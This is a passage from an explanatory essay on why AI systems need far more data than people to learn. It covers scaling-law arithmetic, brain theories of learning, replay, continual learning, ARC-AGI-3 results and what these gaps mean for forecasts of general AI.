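Sutskever's argument about mathematics and programming is also an objection to explaining people's advantage by this kind of inborn knowledge. In his interview with Patel, he grants that evolution probably gave people a great deal for vision, hearing and movement, because their ancestors depended on these for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn skills that no ancestor was selected for, so he thinks their advantage probably comes from some general principle of learning and not a complicated prior.

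The argument is weakened by the fact that a new skill can rely on old abilities. Programming takes language, planning and a sense of cause and effect, and students have practiced all three for more than a decade before their first programming lesson. Students also learn from textbooks that present in a few hundred pages what took mathematicians centuries to discover. But trained language models also have a lot of background knowledge, and they still need the many examples per skill that Patel describes, so background knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

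A LessWrong essay that Byrnes answered in its comments makes the best case for background knowledge as the explanation. According to the essay, a leading language model shown one example of an unfamiliar notation will often use it correctly. The essay argues that children and models both learn a new word or symbol quickly once they have enough knowledge of the world to connect it to. But the model loses what it learned this way when the example is no longer in its input, while a person can remember it for years.

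Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained as a physicist, grants that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving with a driving system's training data is unfair. He proposes a fairer test, in which an existing general-purpose algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then gets 30 hours in a real car. He thinks no algorithm available today would learn to drive this way, because if one could, companies would have used it already. Part of the essay's reply is that the resulting network would be too big for a car's computer.

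### How much data a larger network saves

A brain has more connections than any current language model is believed to have parameters, and larger networks learn more from each example. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured this effect while developing a language model called Chinchilla. They trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

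$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the model's loss on new text, $E$ is the part of that loss that no model can avoid, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were about 0.34 and 0.28.

The formula shows how much data a larger network could save. The computation needed for training is proportional to $N \times D$. For a given amount of computation, the loss is lowest when the gain from a slightly larger network exactly cancels the cost of slightly less text, which happens when

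$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At that point, the parameter term is $0.28/0.34 = 0.82$ times the data term. If the data term is 1, the two add up to 1.82. An infinitely large network would have a parameter term of zero, so its data term could rise to 1.82 without changing the loss. The data term grows as $D$ shrinks, in proportion to $D^{-0.28}$, so the text needed falls by a factor of

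$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} = 1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

| Parameters, compared with the original model | Reduction in text needed for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7-fold |
| 20 times | 4.5-fold |
| 100 times | 6-fold |
| Unlimited | 8.5-fold |

The second row compares a brain with 100 trillion synapses to a language model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's estimate for leading models. The brain is 20 times larger by this measure, but Patel puts the data gap at between a thousandfold and a millionfold, so size could account for only a small part of it. Patel makes the same argument with the size difference rounded to tenfold.

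This calculation is also a problem for the claim about neurons' computation. If one biological neuron computes as much as hundreds of point neurons, a brain matches a much larger network than its synapse count suggests. But a larger network only moves the brain further down the table, at most to the last row.

Errors in the exponents make little difference. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the original fit and got exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, which give a maximum saving of about 7-fold. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that counting the models' parameters in three different ways barely changed the fitted numbers. However small the data exponent is, the saving can't exceed $e^{1/\alpha}$, which is 19-fold when $\alpha$ is 0.34. A thousandfold saving would need an $\alpha$ below 0.15.

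The model's starting size relative to its data matters more. The calculation assumes the two are well matched, but developers often build smaller models because they are cheaper to run. If a model is 14 times too small for its data, its parameter term is twice its data term, and unlimited parameters would cut the text needed about 50-fold. A thousandfold cut would require a model more than 300 times too small. Small model size could explain much of why self-driving cars need more data than people do. According to the essay Byrnes answered, one of Tesla's onboard computers has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. A brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses.

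### Whether the formula applies to brains

Extrapolating from language models to a brain is also risky. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter. A person who has heard and read 200 million words by adulthood has received one word for every 500,000 synapses, a ratio about ten million times lower. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) warns in its title about this kind of extrapolation. Fitting the formula is a further difficulty. The original procedure starts from 4,500 guesses at the five unknown numbers and keeps the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) concerns the Rashomon effect, in which very different sets of numbers fit the same measurements almost equally well.

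Equal loss may also be the wrong standard for comparing people with models, because a person and a model with the same loss could have very different abilities. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next word better than people do, although people are far better at most language tasks.

Gwern mainly argues that very large networks might learn as people do if engineers trained them differently. He would use perhaps 100 trillion parameters and only about 100 million words of text, carefully chosen for variety. He would also raise and lower the learning rate repeatedly, so that large weight changes move the network away from its current solution and small ones let it settle into a new one.

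The idea draws on an effect called grokking. A small network learning arithmetic may first memorise its practice problems and fail on new ones. If training continues long after it has memorised them, the network sometimes finds a general method and starts to get new problems right. Gwern suggests that current language models stop at the memorising stage, and that a huge network could move on to the general one with little data. Such a network would memorise little and do badly on many tests for most of its training, which he thinks resembles children's forgetfulness and uneven progress.

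If Gwern is right, the 8.5-fold limit doesn't apply, because Hoffmann and colleagues measured their exponents under ordinary training. But he calls the proposal speculative, and nobody has tested it at anything like this scale. Grokking has mostly appeared in tiny networks on artificial problems, where it can take hours even for a toy dataset. As a first test that needs little compute, he suggests looking for a training schedule that makes a small model improve faster than usual on unusually hard arithmetic. That would show whether the exponent can change at all.

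Gwern also argues against neuron complexity as the explanation. He says that no proposed brain-like learning rule clearly beats backpropagation, and that the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain with no major new component. One such learning rule, prospective configuration, may be an exception, though only in small networks. Byrnes accepts that the brain could in principle be an enormous language model whose size makes it more efficient with data, but he doesn't believe it, because brains keep learning throughout life and the cortex's small circuits look nothing like the layers of a language model.

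Orhan (2022), in *Can deep learning match the efficiency of human visual long-term memory*, tested prior knowledge and model size together against human performance. He showed image-predicting networks the 2,500 pictures of objects from an earlier experiment, in which people saw each picture once for three seconds and then had to say which of two pictures they had seen. Networks without earlier training needed dozens of exposures to match people. Networks already trained on about a million photographs, or on video from cameras worn by babies, needed about ten.

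After one exposure, even these networks were close to guessing. One network got 51.4% right and another four times as large got 53.2%, a difference within the margin of error. If each fourfold increase in size added two percentage points, a network would need about $10^{19}$ parameters to match people after one exposure, far more than the brain has synapses. If each increase added four points, it would need only $10^{13}$, so the estimate is very unreliable. The pictures were also small, and the babies' video covered about a hundredth of what a ten-year-old has seen.

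### What the learner is trying to do

Training reduces a measure of error called a loss function, which for language models is mainly the error in predicting the next token. In *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist who runs Convergent Research, told Patel that evolution may have given the brain many loss functions, which switch on in different regions at different ages.

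The most detailed version of this idea is Byrnes's theory, which Marblestone describes in an essay for Asterisk. Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and hippocampus, starts with little knowledge and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed from birth and determines what counts as good or bad. It also has its own crude vision, which can detect faces and sudden movement before the cortex has learned to recognise anything.

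A fixed system can't contain the concept of a podcast or a scientist, yet people feel ashamed when they embarrass themselves in front of someone they admire. To explain this, Byrnes proposes circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. For example, when something small and dark scuttles towards a child, the child flinches automatically, and a Thought Assessor learns which activity in the cortex tends to come just before a flinch. Because the cortex uses some of the same cells for the sight, the word and the idea of a spider, the assessor eventually responds when somebody says there is a spider on the child's back, without separate training on that sentence.

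Reward functions would also fit within the genome's limited size. Patel suggests that each might take about a line of computer code, so a thousand would need almost no space. Simple signals can also teach a learner a lot. In a 2012 model by Ullman and colleagues, a rule that detects when one thing makes another move is enough to pick out hands. Hands then help the learner work out where people are looking, since people usually look at what they are handling. A baby with such a rule could learn useful things from ordinary life without anyone labelling anything.

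Some biological evidence fits Byrnes's theory. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory predicts the most inborn wiring. When young songbirds practise, some of their dopamine cells fire according to how close a note is to the one their tutor sang. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine cell, which send signals to different parts of a learning centre.

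All this makes specialised teaching signals plausible, but none of it measures how much data they save. Agent57, an AI system that used rewards for novelty, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari set, but it needed billions of frames of play. Marblestone himself observes that language models learned language without the social instincts people use. The essay Byrnes answered describes him as sceptical that rewards explain much of the gap. He thinks the larger difference is an undiscovered way of learning and planning with an internal model.

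Patel also asked Marblestone whether the machinery inside cells does more than a few lines of code could. Marblestone said he didn't know, but doubted it. To scale all its synapses up or down together, a cell may have to send a signal to its nucleus, make new proteins and ship them back out to the branches. A programmer can do the same by multiplying a list of numbers. On this view, much of a neuron's complexity comes from having to do simple arithmetic with molecules.

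He made an exception for cells in the cerebellum that seem to store a time delay internally, an ability Johansson and colleagues found in ferrets. His view is a guess, but it gives a useful test for any discovery about neurons. If a programmer could reproduce the effect with a trivial change to the weights, the discovery can't explain why AI needs more data.

### Learning from replayed and imagined experience

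A learner can also get more out of each experience by going over it again or by imagining what would have happened if it had acted differently. The 2024 program EfficientZero V2 does both. It turns each game screen into a compact internal code and learns to predict how each possible action will change both the code and the score. It uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves before choosing one. It also goes back over its old games with its latest model, so it can learn something new from early mistakes.

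The standard test allows 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play, on 26 Atari games. The score is

$$\frac{\text{program's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

so 0 means random play and 1 means the level of a human tester who had practised for about two hours. EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43, with a median of 1.29. A few very large wins raised the average, such as 62,000 points against the tester's 8,500 on Asterix. It beat the tester on 15 of the 26 games. On Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring much, it got about 100 points against the tester's 70,000.

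A network of ordinary units can therefore learn many games from as little play as a person, without the person's knowledge of the world. It failed mostly on games that reward exploration, where knowing that keys open doors would help. So prior knowledge and internal models may explain different parts of the gap.

A related program, Dreamer 4, learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without playing it. It trained on recordings of people playing, built its own simulation of the game, and practised inside that. It did better than earlier programs that used 100 times as much data, but it still needed 2,500 hours of recordings, more than a year of full-time play.

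Byrnes objects to measuring a program's experience without counting replay. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, played about 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and simulated the rest, he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. People pay less attention to their surroundings while they replay a memory or work through a chess position. He argues that replay therefore replaces new experience for people instead of adding to it, so a program that replays each experience hundreds of times isn't comparable to a person.

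His objection is right about the total amount of processing, but it matters less when real experience is scarce, as it is for a teenager with ten hours of driving practice. It also doesn't fully account for sleep, when there is hardly any new experience to displace. The hippocampus of a sleeping rat replays routes the rat has run, many times faster than the rat ran them. How much learning this adds in people is still unclear.

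Engineers have begun to do something similar with text. The essay Byrnes answered reports that training a model on the same text up to four times can reduce its loss almost as much as training it once on up to four times as much text. It also describes a 2025 method from Yang and colleagues that trains a model to rewrite its own training documents as new ones on the same subject. Adding these to the training data gave up to 60% of the improvement in question answering that a model got from 20 times as much original text. Both methods use more computation to get more out of each document, and both work with ordinary units.

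### What is left for complex neurons

Even if prior knowledge explains why people learn from less data, complex neurons could be where that knowledge is stored. If evolution has shaped dendrites so that a cell easily detects the patterns that matter in the world, that shape is a form of prior knowledge, as Beniaguev and colleagues' idea of fixed inner layers suggests. A programmer who knew what that knowledge was could build it into a network of point neurons. Complex neurons would then explain how people get their advantage, but AI could have the same advantage without them.

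Model size leaves much less room for neuron complexity to explain the gap. If the Chinchilla formula holds, the extra capacity of complex neurons can't reduce the data needed by more than about 8.5-fold, or perhaps 50-fold compared with an undersized model. Gwern's proposal would remove that limit, but through the training method, using ordinary units.

Evolved goals can guide learning only if the brain can work out which synapses to change, a problem called credit assignment. A feeling of shame signals that something went wrong, but it doesn't identify which of the brain's 100 trillion connections were responsible. Dendrites might deliver the more specific signals needed. Backpropagation already solves this problem in software, so this role for dendrites would help explain how brains learn, but not why they need less data than AI.

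Replay can only work on experiences the brain has already stored. Complex neurons could most plausibly help with this storage step, because Orhan's networks needed about ten exposures to store what people kept after one, and plateau potentials let cells in the hippocampus store an event in a single trial. But an engineer can also store a picture after one exposure, by saving the file or by copying Wu and Maass's simple memory model. And a tenfold advantage in remembering pictures is much smaller than the gap in language, where a child must also apply what it has stored to sentences it has never heard.

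## What current AI systems show about lifelong learning and robustness

A chatbot's weights usually stay fixed after training, so anything it remembers about a user has to be stored outside the network. Some of it is in the model's context, the text it receives as input. Many products also save short notes about a user and add them to later conversations, and most can look up recent events with a search engine. Apart from what is in the notes, the model keeps nothing from past conversations until its developer trains it again.

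### Why developers freeze the weights

One reason is testing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a preprint, argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is losing its certification, and that computing time matters less. By the time a company wants to teach a model something new, the model has benchmark results, safety reviews and perhaps outside approval, all of which apply only to its existing weights.

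The preprint's solution relies on the rounding in compressed model files. A 4-bit file stores each weight as one of 16 levels. If the levels are 0.1 apart, every exact value between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2, so updates that stay within that range leave the released file unchanged. But a model that has learned something behaves differently even if the file is unchanged, so a tester might not accept that the earlier approval still applies.

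The other reason is catastrophic forgetting, which *CLaaS* (2026) describes as worse in larger language models. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts, then checked how well it still answered general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when training could change every weight, and by 71% with a popular method that trains only a small number of added parameters.

With their own method, sparse memory finetuning, the loss was 11%, and the model learned the new facts about as well. The network contains a large table of memory slots, and any one passage of text uses only a few of them. The method changes only the slots that a new fact activates strongly but ordinary text rarely uses. Keeping tasks on separate dendritic branches would protect old memories in much the same way, but this network has no branches, and its slots are ordinary weights.

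Nested Learning, a 2025 design from Google researchers, updates some parts of a network often and others rarely, so the fast parts can pick up new material while the slow parts keep older knowledge. Benna and Fusi's model synapses work on a similar principle. The Google team reported better memory over long texts than existing designs, but in research models far smaller than the leading chatbots.

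### Learning after release

A lifelong learner has to keep old knowledge and also be able to use new knowledge. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models from the openly published Qwen3 family were taught twenty facts, one after another, and tested after each on what they could still do with the earlier ones. The models could easily recite a newly stored fact but had more trouble using it. Training on varied examples of a fact helped them answer new questions about it more than repeating the same sentence did.

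Some of the forgetting was also only partial. A model that no longer answered correctly could still assign the forgotten fact a higher probability than it did before learning it. This suggests the fact was still in the weights, but later training had made it harder to retrieve. Similarly, people sometimes can't recall a name but recognise it at once.

Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology, supplies the varied examples automatically. Inc. Russia reports that the team invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup, so that no model could have read about them. A language model then wrote news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about each event. After training on this material, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions about the events correctly, compared with 54% after one of the best alternative methods. It sometimes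 got exact numbers wrong, such as the wind speed of a fictional hurricane, and looking up such numbers in a database worked better.

A football fan can learn from one headline that Brazil won the cup, and still discuss it years later. Synapse needs many synthetic articles to learn the same fact. So these methods reduce forgetting, but they make up for poor sample efficiency by generating more data.

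In a newer approach, a model edits its own weights without training. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave a model access to its 27 billion weights, some graded maths problems and a programming tool. In its best session, the model made an edit that raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But it withdrew its edit in five of the eight reported sessions, and every session began from the original weights, so gains did not accumulate. The team posted the work in November 2026, and nobody appears to have replicated it.

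Test-time training does change a program's weights for each new problem, but only temporarily. In a typical version, the program is given a visual puzzle with three worked examples. It makes extra copies of the examples with the grid rotated or the colours swapped, trains on those for a few minutes, answers the question and then restores its old weights, so it keeps nothing it learned. The method has been very useful in the ARC Prize, a competition built on Chollet's visual puzzles, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls it a breakthrough of the 2024 round.

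No leading chatbot is publicly known to update its weights from individual conversations as they happen. The products that come closest have narrower uses. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) announces a continual-learning feature in MVTec's factory inspection software, which lets a network adapt as the production line changes. Cursor, which makes a code editor, said in 2025 that it was retraining its autocomplete model on users' reactions and releasing new versions several times a day. All users share that model, so it learns what programmers in general accept rather than one person's habits.

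There is some evidence that continual learning helps in manufacturing, where keeping all the old sensor readings is often impractical. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested it on five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations. Cost-related measures were more than 40% lower than with the alternatives. Predicting machine faults is a much smaller problem than keeping a general assistant up to date, but retaining old skills is useful in a factory too.

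These methods have made progress without simulating dendrites or otherwise making the units more complex. They control which weights can change, how often they change, or what the network trains on. They haven't closed the gap with people, so they don't show that point neurons are enough for lifelong learning.

### How ARC-AGI-3 compares people and machines

AI systems improved far more during 2026 at a different problem, learning an unfamiliar task quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released in March. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square, but isn't told the controls, the rules or the goal. The games require only the kinds of inborn knowledge Chollet described, such as the idea that objects persist, and avoid words, numbers and familiar pictures. Each game has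 at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, 55 are reserved for official testing and 55 for the competition. People can solve all of them.

The score depends on how many moves a player needs. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula for one completed level:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

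Here $a$ is the number of moves the system took and $h$ is roughly the median number for people playing for the first time. Unfinished levels score zero. A system that takes twice as many moves as a person gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes three times as many gets 11%. The first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2 and so on, and a game's score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight.

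In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21. Suppose a system matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as many moves on the next two and then gets stuck. Its score is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.25}{21} \approx 23\%$$

In March, every leading AI system scored below 1%. A system would score 0.5% if it finished only the first level, which is meant to be easy, and took three times as many moves as a person.

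The rules then changed slightly. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) explains that the human standard was the second-best player until 14 April, when the foundation republished 15 of the games. Earlier and later scores therefore aren't strictly comparable, but the change is far too small to explain the results that followed.

### From under 1% to 100%

The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of official scores, with scores from a standard setup. The standard score for GPT-6 Astra comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other three come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small news site.

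| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Highest official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 70.3% | 100% |

A harness is the software around a model that shows it each screen and passes on its moves. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other kind, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condenses old material when the context fills up. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is what a system would score if it finished every level with about 26% more moves than the human standard. With the adapter, it beat the median person on 96% of levels.

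OpenAI had shown how much this matters in July. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old context, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that it uses a common setup to keep comparisons between companies fair.

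The standard harness is better for ranking models, but the adapter is probably the fairer comparison with people, because a person playing a new game remembers why she made her last move. The weights stayed fixed in both cases, so all the learning took place in the context. The jump from 62.7% to 99.95% came from a better memory outside the network. A more complex neuron would not have helped, because the problem was that the model kept losing its earlier reasoning.

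OpenAI doesn't publish the full design of its models, so nobody outside can rule out an unusual unit in GPT-6 Astra. Open models provide clearer evidence. Tufa Labs won an early round of the ARC-AGI-3 competition with Qwen 3.6, an open language model with 27 billion weights. ARC Prize reports that the team credited its gains to better base models and to giving the model pictures as well as text, and that hand-made tools hurt performance. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that Tufa Labs later won the final with 72.56%, under rules that allowed only one graphics chip, nine hours and no internet.

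This is strong evidence that people's ability to work out a new game in a few minutes doesn't require complex neurons, but weaker evidence about sample efficiency over a lifetime. The score counts only moves in the new game, not earlier learning, which for a language model includes all its training text. It also leaves out thinking, and GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game. The model itself doesn't retain what it learned, so if it played the same game the next day without its notes, it would have to work out the rules again.

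According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize itself pointed out another limit, which is that the games are small, closed worlds where the same move always has the same effect. A nurse who has just joined a hospital ward has to learn in a larger, more open environment.

### Better learners or better prepared?

A system can do well on a seemingly unfamiliar game because it learns quickly or because it has trained on similar games. The foundation suspects that the second explanation applied to its earlier puzzles. While solving one of them, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the right colours for ARC puzzles, but the instructions mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful attempts, millions of times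 over. After that, most new puzzles resemble something in the training data.

This can happen without developers intending it. Sutskever told Patel that companies want good scores when they release a model, so existing tests probably inspire the practice tasks they build. Patel goes further in *The data black hole at the center of AI* and doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in training over the past few years. He describes reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, as a way of producing good data. The model makes many attempts, a checker picks out the successful ones, and the model learns to produce more like them.

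A private test called Witness, which like ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, provides some evidence. *Witness* (2026) explains that the two tests score moves the same way, except that the human standard for Witness comes from team members who hadn't seen the rules. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, a record at the time. The Decoder reports that it improved on the previous version by far less on Witness, where its score of 43.4 tied with two other models. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 described the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor.

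Guanghan Ning, who built Witness, thinks this pattern is consistent with the model having trained on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Both could be right. The comparison involves only a few games and a model that several others have since overtaken.

Practice on similar games may explain much of the models' improvement, but that wouldn't simply be cheating, because people's speed also depends on preparation, as Dubey and colleagues found with their redrawn game. GPT-6 Astra wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, much as EMPA kept track of possible rules. EMPA's designers gave it the necessary concepts, whereas Astra acquired them in training. To find out how much data that took, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical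 models, one without any puzzle games, and compare their scores. No company has published such a comparison.

### What small children see

At the start of 2026, children were still ahead of AI models on some simple visual tasks. *BabyVision* (2026) tests abilities that develop before language, with 388 questions of 22 types. Examples include finding which of several tangled lines leads to a particular object and which of several nearly identical shapes is different. In January, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, behind six-year-olds and far behind adults, who averaged 94.1%. Models have improved greatly on other visual tests since then, so the gap has probably shrunk.

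The January result is still striking because the same models could answer university-level questions about pictures, whereas children learn these skills in the opposite order. One likely cause is that the model converts a picture into internal codes suited to describing it in words. The phrase "several tangled lines", for example, describes the puzzle well but doesn't help solve it. To test whether language is the obstacle, the researchers also made a version that models answer by drawing, for instance by tracing the line.

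If the problem lies in how images enter the network, a better image encoder built from ordinary units could fix it. Children's success alone doesn't make the problem evidence for neuron complexity, because children can also follow a line with their eyes from one end to the other.

### When the input changes

In 2021 Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared 90 people with a large set of image-recognition networks on pictures distorted, for example, by adding noise or removing colour. Earlier networks had been much worse than people at recognising such pictures. The best networks now beat people on most of the test sets, although people saw each picture only briefly. Networks trained on 10 to 1,000 times as many pictures also made more human-like mistakes. The gap narrowed in networks with ordinary artificial units, but largely because of extra data that people don't need.

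Robustness can also be tested by changing a task's rules instead of its pictures. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) gave people and OpenAI's GPT models letter puzzles of the form "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" They then shuffled the order of the alphabet and told everyone the new order. People did about as well as before, while the models got much worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models' weakness was counting positions in a list. When they let GPT-4 write and run short programs, it could solve the shuffled puzzles too. These models are now several generations old, but the exchange shows why a failure of robustness is poor evidence about neurons, since a tool fixed this one without any change to the model's weights.

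Networks are least robust to deliberate attacks. Someone who knows a network's weights can alter a picture of an elephant so slightly that people would dismiss the change as a flaw in the image, yet the network will confidently call it a clock. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found that such alterations also bias people's choices slightly in the same direction, though people still see an elephant.

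More data has helped less against attacks than against ordinary distortion, which leaves some room for an explanation based on how the brain processes each input. Candidates include complex neurons, feedback between brain areas, and eyes that take several looks at the same thing. Chavlis and Poirazi tested their dendritic networks only against random noise, which is much easier to resist than noise designed by an attacker. A simple way to test whether dendritic branches help would be to attack dendritic and ordinary networks of the same size, trained on the same pictures.

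## Whether the learning gaps should change forecasts of general AI

In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that human neurons might do more computing than researchers think, and that if this plays an important role, building AI that learns like a person "might be more difficult". He didn't say how likely this was or how much difficulty it would add. He also said that people are proof that such learning is possible, and that he had ideas about how machines could do it but couldn't discuss them. He still thought some general principle of learning was behind people's abilities.

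His remark should push back a forecast of general AI only if four things are true. People must keep their lead in learning for years to come, and that lead must matter for general AI, which usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Complex neurons must be the cause of the lead, and computers must have no way to get the same effect with less computation. If any of these is false, a forecaster can ignore neuron complexity.

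### Does general AI have to learn like a person?

Whether the learning gaps should change forecasts depends partly on how general AI is defined. Sutskever points out that a human isn't a general AI in the usual sense, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn as they go. He pictures a future superintelligence as a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. If general AI means a system that can learn like this, the learning gaps are most of what stands in the way. If it only means a system that can do the work, its skills could be trained in beforehand, however inefficiently.

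Patel thinks wasteful training may be good enough for office work. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from mid-2026, he imagines a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Training her would make no sense, because human lives are too short and she could work on only one project at a time afterward. A model can do all that reading in parallel, and its developer can spread the cost over billions of sessions. Many office tasks are also common, so developers can add examples of them to the training data.

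The cost of teaching a model a skill becomes trivial only if many people use that skill. Suppose the expert examples and computing cost $5 million. If customers use the skill ten million times, training costs 50 cents a use. If they use it 500 times, training costs $10,000 a use, and hiring a person is probably cheaper. For some skills, few examples are available at any price. Psychotherapists, for instance, rarely record their sessions, for privacy reasons.

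Patel expects jobs to differ in how much they depend on situations that nobody can train for in advance. Much of the work of bank tellers and travel agents was predictable enough for older software to take over. Software engineers often face problems unlike anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

Long projects are especially hard for models to learn from. In the usual training method, as Sutskever describes it, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades its answer, and it learns nothing until then. A month-long project would give it one grade, whereas a person would learn from each setback along the way. Sutskever thinks developers could narrow this difference with a value function, a running estimate of how well the work is going. He adds that models can learn the same things without one, but more slowly.

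Developers can copy software, which may make up for its slow learning. Patel suggested to Sutskever that copies of one model could do different jobs and combine what they learned, which human minds can't do. If 10,000 copies work for a day, together they collect 27 years of experience. A model that needs a thousand times as much experience as a person would then learn in one day what a person learns in ten days. This requires a way to add new lessons without wiping out old ones, and it works best where many copies do similar work and get feedback on how well they did it.

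The gap may also not last. According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research and then have the automated researchers find ways to learn from less data. He leaves open whether systems that learn inefficiently can solve that problem. On ARC-AGI-3, models came to learn unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people, which shows that one kind of learning gap could close within a year without any known change to the artificial neuron.

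### The same gap, opposite forecasts

Even those who agree that AI systems learn far less efficiently than people disagree about when general AI will arrive. Some sceptics take the gap as evidence that general AI is a long way off. They cite AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which learned from 971,000 human games and then played itself for the equivalent of thousands of years. Professional players need a few years at most. The sceptics argue that more computing can't make up the difference, because there isn't enough data for many skills and the world keeps changing after training ends. They add that nobody knows how to make AI systems learn like people.

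This argument is strongest for work that changes quickly and leaves few records. Its weak point is inferring "not soon" from "nobody knows how". People usually don't know how to do something until somebody works it out, so not knowing is poor evidence of how long working it out will take.

Byrnes also thinks that current methods lack something fundamental, but he expects general AI to follow quickly once somebody finds it. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he assumes for the sake of argument that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and that people could understand it but haven't discovered it yet. He gives at least a 25% chance that developers would be training such systems on an industrial scale within ten years of the discovery, for under $10 million per training run.

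Byrnes bases his estimate of the delay on the history of neural networks. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the current boom, appeared in 2012, and by 2019 OpenAI had built GPT-2, which had more than a billion parameters. He thinks a new algorithm would take perhaps three to six years to reach the same stage, because much of the equipment, money and expertise would carry over.

These two views are compatible, since one is about how long a discovery will take and the other is about how fast progress will be after it. Someone who accepts both should expect little warning, because the learning gap would stay wide until shortly before it closed.

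Patel's view is somewhere in between. He argues that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether", because enlarging current models could cut the data they need by a factor of about ten at most, far too little to close the gap. This resembles the sceptics' view, but he expects models to do a great deal of valuable work without closing the gap.

Another possibility is that nothing fundamental is missing and learning from less data mainly takes more computing. EfficientZero V2 and Synapse both used extra computing to make up for scarce data, the first by replaying games and the second by using synthetic articles. General AI built this way would probably need more computing in total than today's systems, and the cheap training runs Byrnes describes would not be possible.

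Marblestone, who thinks reward functions matter more than the machinery inside cells, told Patel that his forecast was around ten years. When Patel asked whether data efficiency was the main reason, Marblestone said part of it was how different language models are from the brain. He would have been more confident that the field was on the right track if more brain-like methods had produced equally capable systems.

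### How much computing a human lifetime takes

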